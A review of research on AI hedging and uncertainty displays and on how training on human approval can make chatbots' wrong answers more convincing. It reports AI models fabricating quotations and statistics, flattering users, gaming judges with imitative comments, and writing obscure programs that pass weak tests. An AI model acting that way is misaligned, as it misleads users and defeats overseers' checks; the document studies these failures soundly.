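*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how readers respond to hedges. In September 2023, 404 US adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers, four right and four wrong, based on output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing.

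One group saw AI answers with no hedges. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges |
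|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Correct overall | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 65% | 33% | 48% | 40% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and their confidence in it, and made their own answers more accurate. Most of the gain in accuracy came from questions the AI got wrong. On those questions, 67% of people gave the AI's wrong answer when it didn't hedge, and 52% did when it hedged in the first person. Some people would have been wrong anyway, since 35% of those without AI gave the same wrong answers. Kim and colleagues had not planned to analyze the AI's right and wrong answers separately, so those results are less certain than the overall ones.

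Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but the evidence is mixed. Only the first-person group was significantly more accurate than the group without hedges, yet the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement with the hedged answers more. In the impersonal group, agreement fell from 85% on unhedged answers to 71% on hedged ones. In the first-person group it fell from 80% to 73%, which was not a significant difference.

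The first-person group seems to have done better partly because people became more cautious about every answer. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, 44% of them still answered correctly, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. People may take "I'm not sure" as a sign of a weak system and "it's not clear" as a sign of a hard question. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group.

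The hedges helped even though they were random, probably because they prompted people to look for answers elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Searching was a good idea in this experiment because the AI was right only half the time, while people working without it were right 74% of the time.

With a more accurate AI, random hedges could make people less accurate. Suppose the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had responded to its right and wrong answers as they did in the study. In the impersonal group, accuracy would have been about 92% on unhedged answers and 81% on hedged ones, because people would also have abandoned many right answers. In the first-person group, hedging would have lowered accuracy by about 3 points. As models improve, it therefore matters more that hedges fall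 on wrong answers.

### Percentages, diagrams and shaded words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used a similar design with 192 US adults, none of whom worked in medicine. Participants answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. Instead of hedging in words, the researchers displayed the model's uncertainty in one of three ways:

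- **For the whole answer:** a red bar showed one percentage, based on the model's own estimate.
- **For each reasoning step:** a diagram broke the answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, each with a percentage.
- **For each word:** red shading marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability when it wrote them.

A fourth group saw the answers with no sign of uncertainty. Each group had 48 people.

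| Display | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step | 67% | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Word-by-word shading made people agree with the AI more often, apparently whether its answer was right or wrong. This increase was barely statistically significant, and the researchers tested three displays on many outcomes, so it could be due to chance.

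Shading might reassure people because most words in fluent prose are easy to predict, so most of the page stays unshaded even when the main claim is false. A word can also be improbable simply because the model could have phrased the sentence differently. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

The step-by-step diagram reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened at least one link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They also reported basing their answer on the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. The diagram also set out the reasons for and against each answer, so people may have responded more to the extra structure than to the percentages.

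Less checking did not noticeably lower accuracy, perhaps because checking did not help much on these questions. One participant reported carefully verifying the answers by web search and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. The whole-answer bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers. This lower confidence offers some protection if it leads people to ask a doctor, but the experiment ended before participants could do so.

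### Why the two experiments may disagree

The most obvious difference is between words and numbers. Kim and colleagues replaced the plain "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer with a hedge, so readers could hardly miss it and no longer had a one-word answer to copy. A bar or diagram leaves the answer sounding as sure as before, and readers have to work out what a percentage means. One participant complained, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined".

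The warnings also differed in strength. Kim and colleagues had the AI express doubt about half of its answers, regardless of its actual confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's actual estimates of its uncertainty. They did not select these estimates for quality, and they warn that they are often too confident. A display that shows little uncertainty about a wrong answer gives people no reason to check it. Some participants noticed that the model's certainty did not match the quality of its answers.

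The newer experiment also had less room for improvement. Without any display, people correctly answered about 48% of the questions that the AI got wrong. Kim's participants reached the same share with first-person hedges, and 33% without them. Many participants in the newer experiment said they already knew that AI makes mistakes. Most had a degree, and the screen included a search panel. With 48 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

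The two experiments differed in too many ways to show that words work better than numbers. They do suggest that a warning helps most when readers are trusting, the doubt is impossible to overlook and a better source is available.

### Errors that readers can find for themselves

When readers act on a hedge, they rely on the model's judgment of its own answer, whereas sources and contradictions can help them find an error without it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* describes a June 2024 study, run before its experiment with 308 adults, in which researchers watched 16 people each answer three questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted the error in 9 of them.

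Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT how confident it was or why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

Opening sources seems to have helped more. Across both attempts, participants answered correctly in 11 cases where ChatGPT was wrong, and they had checked sources in 7 of them. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer at first, then found the mistake by reading a source.

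In the larger experiment, sources alone made people less likely to agree with wrong answers. But when a wrong answer came with both sources and an explanation, agreement was 77%, almost as high as with neither. When the AI was wrong, sources alone also made people more confident in their final answers (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 with neither), although fewer than a third of these people had the right answer.

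Readers can spot a contradiction without checking an outside source. One explanation said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave the figures as 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers expected most people to notice them because the answers were short and needed no specialist knowledge. In a long legal opinion, a lay reader might not realise that two statements conflict.

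Si, Goyal and colleagues compared AI explanations with search engines in an experiment with 80 crowd workers (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*). People who read the explanations checked claims faster than people who used a search engine, and about as accurately. But they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong, so a model's own explanation is a poor way to catch its mistakes.

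### Whether models hedge on the right answers

Early chatbots seldom hedged unless users asked them to. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families 284 exam questions between June and November 2023. Without special instructions, at most about 5% of answers included words expressing certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for such words, 65% of answers included them, but six of the nine models expressed certainty significantly more often than doubt.

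Answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for answers that expressed doubt. Readers therefore had reason to trust the confident answers more than the doubtful ones, but still not to trust them very much.

Readers also tend to treat an answer without a hedge as confident, even if it contains no statement of certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on answers with openings such as "I'm certain it's" about 90% of the time, and on those with plain openings such as "The answer is" almost as often. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

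In Kim's experiment, at least, hedging some answers did not make people more likely to accept errors in the rest. The impersonal group accepted about 67% of wrong answers that had no hedge, the same share as people who never saw a hedge. Still, one participant's comment fits the worry that hedging some answers makes the others look safer than they are: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct".

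Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people learn to use an AI's hedges. In a game of 50 questions about capital cities, players gained a point for relying on the AI's answer when it was right, lost one for relying on it when it was wrong, and scored nothing for choosing to look the answer up instead. After each round, they learned whether the AI had been right. When the AI expressed certainty only about right answers and doubt only about wrong ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time.

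Another group saw the AI make five confident errors in the first 20 rounds. In the remaining 30, the AI's wording matched its accuracy perfectly, but players made the right choice only 86% of the time because the early errors had made them worse at using that wording. When the AI's early mistakes were hedges on right answers instead, players recovered fully and made the right choice 98% of the time. These were small groups playing a game with immediate feedback. Without that feedback, people may never learn how far to trust a chatbot's hedges, even if it hedges in the right places.

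### What hedging words mean to newer models

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked whether models use hedging words consistently, even if those words mean something different than when people use them. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when it was uncertain, so the study doesn't show how often these models hedge without being told to.

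To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they asked it the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted that sentence:

confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / all new answers)

If 3 of 10 new answers contradict a sentence, the model's confidence in it is scored as 0.7. Liu and Cohan averaged this score over all the sentences that contained a given phrase, such as "I think", to find the phrase's typical confidence. The method measures how consistent a model's answers are, so a model that makes the same mistake every time would count as fully confident.

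Predicting GPT-5's confidence from the typical confidence of the phrase it used gave an average error of 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set, but 26 points on questions from a different set. A reader who had learned how much confidence "probably" signals in GPT-5's trivia answers could therefore be badly misled by the same word in its medical answers. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 8 and 12 points, but its phrases barely differed from one another in typical confidence, so any phrase would have predicted its confidence about equally well.

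Most models kept their phrases in roughly the same order of confidence across sets of questions, but this was largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When they left it out for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between the orderings fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A reader may therefore learn much more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

A phrase such as "very likely" can also indicate a different level of certainty in a model's answer than readers take it to mean. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared published human ratings of 115 phrases with values for GPT-4o. They chose the values that best predicted which of GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions were right.

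| Phrase | Human rating | Value fitted for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

People understand "very likely" as a strong statement, but when GPT-4o used it, it was a weaker sign of a right answer than "I think". The fitted values are scores that help separate right answers from wrong ones, not the share of answers that were right, so the zero for "likely" does not mean that every such answer was wrong. Values for rare phrases can also be unstable, because the researchers fitted them to only 300 questions from each set.

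How confident an answer's wording sounded to people separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where a randomly chosen right answer sounded more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one only 41% of the time, so relying on the wording was worse than guessing.

Readers don't all agree on how much confidence a phrase expresses. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had speakers of seven languages read AI answers and mark the lowest and highest confidence each one might express. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful phrases than most other groups did, while Japanese speakers read less into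 the most confident ones. The study had no more than ten people per language, so these differences may not hold for whole populations, but a hedge that makes English readers careful could fail to do so when translated.

Replacing the words with a percentage would remove this ambiguity but might make the warning less accurate. Terranova and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by consistency across repeated answers, then hedges, and lastly the percentages that models stated when asked. Villavicencio and colleagues based their whole-answer bar on a percentage the model stated, which may be another reason it did not help.

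### Whether users will accept a less confident chatbot

Even if hedges work, developers might avoid them because customers prefer confident answers, and there is some evidence for this. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how much they would want to use the AI system, on a scale from 1 to 5. The group that saw first-person hedges, which improved people's answers the most, rated it 2.91, significantly lower than the group that saw no hedges (3.25) and the group that saw impersonal hedges (3.36).

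Hedging may do less commercial harm in practice than the experiment suggests, because its AI hedged half its answers, far more than an accurate model would need to. The hedges also made little difference to how trustworthy people found the system (3.90 without hedges, 3.86 with first-person ones). The impersonal hedge did not reduce people's desire to use the system, although its benefit for accuracy was smaller and not statistically significant.

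Zhou and colleagues looked for the same preference in ratings that developers use for training, in which people had chosen the better of two texts. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. Strong expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%, compared with 2.72%), so the raters preferred plain statements with neither, which readers still treat as confident.

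The difference is small, and accuracy may explain part of it. If hedged texts were more often wrong, as they were when Zhou and colleagues tested the nine models, a rater who cared only about accuracy would reject them more often. Researchers would have to compare equally accurate hedged and unhedged texts to find out whether people dislike hedging itself.

Zhou and colleagues found a stronger preference against hedging in a reward model, a program that learns from people's ratings and then scores a chatbot's answers during training. They had an openly available one from the OpenAssistant project score different openings for an answer about a capital city. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The openings contained no actual answer, so the penalty for hedging a complete, correct answer could be smaller.

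## Whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Developers use reward models' scores to train chatbots, so a reward model that gives hedged answers low scores, like the one Zhou and colleagues tested, affects readers. If the people who rate answers can't tell right answers from wrong ones, training on their approval might make a chatbot more convincing without making it right more often. One experiment seemed to show this, but other researchers have since found serious problems with its design.

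### How training on ratings works

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes RLHF in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, mainly by having it imitate good answers.
2. People compare answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model on these choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

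In the usual version of step 2, the difference between two scores determines how often people should prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If raters pick A three times out of four, A's score should be about 1.1 higher than B's. Step 3 then looks for the model π that maximises

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *x* is a question, *y* is the model's answer and *r* is the reward model's score. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, the model at the start of this step. A larger β keeps the model closer to π_ref, even when moving further would raise the score.

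This formula has no term for correctness, which affects the score only if raters recognise and reward it. If they approve a persuasive wrong answer as often as a right one, both get the same score, and training does not favour the right one.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the formula's exact solution to study what training amplifies. Ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β), then rescales them to add up to one. In an invented example, half of a model's answers are right, and 20% of both the right and the wrong answers are persuasive. One group of raters judges answers only by persuasiveness, and another only by correctness. Each group picks the kind of answer it favours three times out of four. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the favoured kind of answer by nine.

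| Of 100 answers | Before training | Raters reward persuasiveness | Raters reward correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and persuasive | 10 | 35 | 18 |
| Right and plain | 40 | 15 | 72 |
| Wrong and persuasive | 10 | 35 | 2 |
| Wrong and plain | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Right in total | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Share of wrong answers that are persuasive | 20% | 69% | 20% |

Training on approval from raters who can't check answers leaves the number of right answers unchanged but makes most of the wrong ones persuasive. Real raters can probably check some answers but not others. If right answers were more often persuasive to begin with, rewarding persuasiveness would also raise accuracy, but the remaining errors would still become more persuasive.

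Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule for any trait that an answer either has or lacks:

change in the trait's share = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

Here *p* is the trait's share before training, *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average values of e^(*r*/β) for answers with and without it, and *Z* is the average for all answers. For persuasiveness in the example, *p* is 0.2, *m*₁ is 9, *m*₀ is 1 and *Z* is 2.6, so the share rises by 49 percentage points, from 20% to 69%. Training can amplify a trait only if the model already shows it sometimes. A few answers with very high scores can also outweigh many ordinary ones, because the exponential magnifies large differences in score.

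According to Lambert, RLHF mostly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, while developers also train chatbots on problems that a program can check. The danger that training makes wrong answers more convincing should therefore be greatest in fields without such checks, such as medicine and law.

### More approval without more right answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared small models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model wrote programs to solve assigned problems.

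Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. They could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on public votes comparing chatbots. They didn't have enough ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the judges, who in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

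| | Reading, judgments of arguments | Reading, public votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers more often. The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points, from the first reading setup and the programming task respectively. In that reading setup, people judged the RLHF-trained model's answers less accurately than they would have by tossing a coin.

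The false positive rates come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. Carelessness can't explain it either, because people used the full three minutes on both models' answers to the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

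Wen and colleagues also read the answers and the judges' comments to see what training had changed. Before training, the model often invented irrelevant or nonsensical evidence, but afterwards the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one answer about open-access journals, it made up quotations full of figures on how much open publishing would add to national economies. The judge agreed with the answer because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

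In other answers, the trained model picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong choice. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which judges easily noticed, while the trained model defended the wrong option throughout. Its reasoning errors were also subtler, such as a plausible but mistaken account of cause and effect.

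The trained model's faulty programs didn't contain the mistakes judges usually looked for, such as reading past the end of a list. They were also harder to follow, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so judges relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

This doesn't require an intention to deceive, because training made high-scoring answers more probable and those answers tended to have these features. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose and the false positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

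The judges had the passage or could run the program, so they were not quite lay readers and might have found many errors with more time. The experiment therefore tests people who lack the time to check an answer, and the results may differ for people who lack the knowledge.

### Stories cut too short to answer the questions

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally meant to build on the experiment. When they reran the reading task, each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen's team had published chose B 88.5% of the time.

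They traced this to the training code, which cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), although the stories averaged about 5,000. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that the cuts made about 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model scored each argument using only the question and the two options, without the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

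The answering model saw so little of the story that it could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. Making its argument sound better was almost the only way the answering model could raise its score. Chandna and colleagues write that the paper doesn't mention these limits, although a table in its appendix shows that the reward model's inputs didn't include the passage.

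They then reran training with the reward model based on public votes, but gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. Their instructions said that a program would mark which quotations appeared in the story, and the reward model was supposed to treat the rest as unreliable. That would discourage the invented quotations that had fooled people in the original study.

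The rerun covers only one of the three setups, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also made several changes at once. To separate the effects, they kept the new model but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story mattered. But they defined reward hacking (raising the training score without doing the task better) as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that no longer happened. The original decline must therefore have depended partly on the older model or its instructions, which contradicts their summary's claim that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the missing text.

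Their definition is also narrower than the problem that matters to readers. If the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, the arguments may still have become more convincing, but only a study with human participants could determine whether they have.

Wen's team replied that they had left out the passage deliberately. They argued that raters with little time can't check a long source either, so a reward model without the source is a realistic substitute for them. They also said that widely used training software often shortens texts, though they accepted that the largest developers may have enough computing power to avoid this.

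### How much of the finding survives

The reply is a reasonable defence of the reward model. Someone rating an answer about a headache or a lease has no passage that contains the solution, so a reward model trained on such ratings may be almost as poor at recognising correct advice as this one. But the judges in the human study had the story, so the reward model had less information than the people it was meant to imitate.

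Shortening the story for the answering model made the reading task less realistic, because a developer would normally let a model read the whole document it has to answer questions about. The model usually couldn't find the right answer, so the task can't show how training affects a model that could give either a correct answer or one that only sounds correct.

The critique contains no challenge to the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, so that finding still stands. It shows that training can make errors more convincing when the reward doesn't depend on correctness and the model has little chance of improving its accuracy. But it doesn't establish that ordinary RLHF raises the false positive rate by 24 points, and the critique gives good reason to think the usual effect is smaller.

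However, the rerun doesn't show that errors are still as easy to spot after training. The improved model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody tested whether people found those errors more convincing. Accuracy can improve while the remaining errors become harder to catch, as in the example with right and persuasive answers.

The programming result is less affected by the critique. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and programs had to fit within 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that judges found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task without those limits. The reward was also unusually simple, since any program that passed two easy tests received the full reward, so the result is better evidence about weak tests than about reward models trained on ratings.

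### How strongly raters prefer agreement

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found this tendency in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user questioned its answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2.

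Those models are long out of date, but the researchers also looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for training. They used GPT-4 to label each pair for 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers. When the researchers selected or trained for answers that scored highly on the reward model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

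Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated cases where agreement was appropriate from cases that called for a correction. They applied an AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, to three sets of ratings. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

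| | Paid crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | Public votes (Chatbot Arena) | Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or personal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and in all three sets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, which makes it less likely that human ratings simply teach models to flatter people. Still, a model trained on many cases where the user is right might learn to agree more generally.

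Training can also amplify a weak preference. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, the crowdworkers chose it about 59% of the time. If nothing else affected the score, training with β at 0.5 would roughly double the odds of the model giving the more agreeable answer. But many other qualities affect the score, and some favour correcting the user.

Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

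The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and picked the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. A reward model can therefore encourage corrections in most cases and still make errors worse in a large minority.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

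The clearest commercial example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. It believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

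Before launch, the new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

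In its shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat concerns about behaviour, including false statements, as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials went well.

OpenAI gave these explanations without publishing measurements. It called them an early assessment and said several changes may have contributed, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up ratings mattered. The company also didn't report whether answers on law or medicine became less accurate.

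It does show that a developer can release a worse model because users like it, as the argument about selling flawed AI systems predicts. But OpenAI withdrew this model within days, partly because anyone could notice the change in tone. Users would find it much harder to notice a subtle legal error becoming slightly more common.

### Paid raters and ordinary users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has encouraged misleading behaviour in real products, but they doubt that the experiment they examine reveals much about standard RLHF with paid raters. A developer can train paid raters, choose specialists, give them sources and pay for enough time. Chatbot users usually rate an answer on the spot, before they know whether the advice worked.

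Users also rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this should increase sycophancy, because someone whose question is based on a misconception may reward an answer that shares it. A separate rater might not have the same misconception. They haven't tested this conjecture.

The comparison of rating datasets provides mixed evidence. Public voters preferred agreement more strongly than crowdworkers did when the stakes were high or a moral claim was invalid, but overall the crowdworkers' preference was slightly stronger. The datasets contain different questions and answers, so the differences may not come from the raters. The crowdworkers were also asked to act as if they had written the requests, so they are an imperfect example of independent raters.

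Paid raters can also lack the knowledge to check an answer. A crowdworker who knows no law may follow the rating instructions carefully and still reward a confident error. The distinction between paid raters and users matters mainly because a developer can replace that crowdworker with a lawyer but can't choose which users press the thumbs-up button.

### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

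If people rate answers too early, one remedy is to show them the outcome first. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a language model played the customer, and only the chatbot could see each product's features. The customer chose what to buy, then rated the conversation either immediately or after learning more about the outcome, such as whether the product met its needs.

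When the researchers trained a version of Llama 2 on immediate ratings, the simulated customers became more satisfied while the quality of their purchases fell. In one case, a customer wanted an 8K television, and the chatbot falsely said that two of the three options were 8K. A chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome correctly said that none were.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama 3 with 200 people. Buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, and less if the person paid more than necessary.

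| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with both chatbots before they learned the outcome. But those who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. A developer who measured satisfaction only right after the conversation would have had little reason to prefer the better chatbot.

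The method worked well here partly because the simulation had a complete list of product features. In principle, the method doesn't need such a list. The simulated outcome only has to be independent of what the chatbot told the customer, so that the chatbot gains nothing by making people too optimistic. But if the simulation wrongly predicts that a contract clause will hold up in court, raters will still reward bad legal advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex situations with several stages will need more elaborate simulations.

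### Training a critic to argue against each answer

Another approach is to help the rater find errors. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without having the correct answers. In the debate version, the stronger model also acted as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge decided. If six of the judge's eight votes accepted a solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

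Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions eventually got worse. The solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. Debate's stability may matter more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

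The critic also needed a length limit. Without one, it won almost every debate by writing long criticisms, because the judge was biased towards longer text. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain subtle errors. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned during training to attack them, sometimes over trivial ambiguities in the question. With a weaker judge, it often made up quotations and errors. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with false objections.

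No humans acted as judges, and every problem had a definite answer. In medicine or law, a lay reader might find a false objection as convincing as a sound one. People in the experiment by Palod and colleagues accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against than when they saw only an argument in favour. This is slight evidence that seeing both sides helps, but the model that wrote those arguments hadn't been trained to persuade readers.

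Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges instructed either to emphasise or to play down values such as empathy and social harmony, which they had picked as likely to encourage sycophancy. Emphasising these values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with playing them down.

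Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction that subtracts points when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty would stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model this way. The method also requires a person or program to identify the user's belief as false, which for a question about a lease or a headache again takes someone who knows the field.

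## What public and expert votes on AI answers reward

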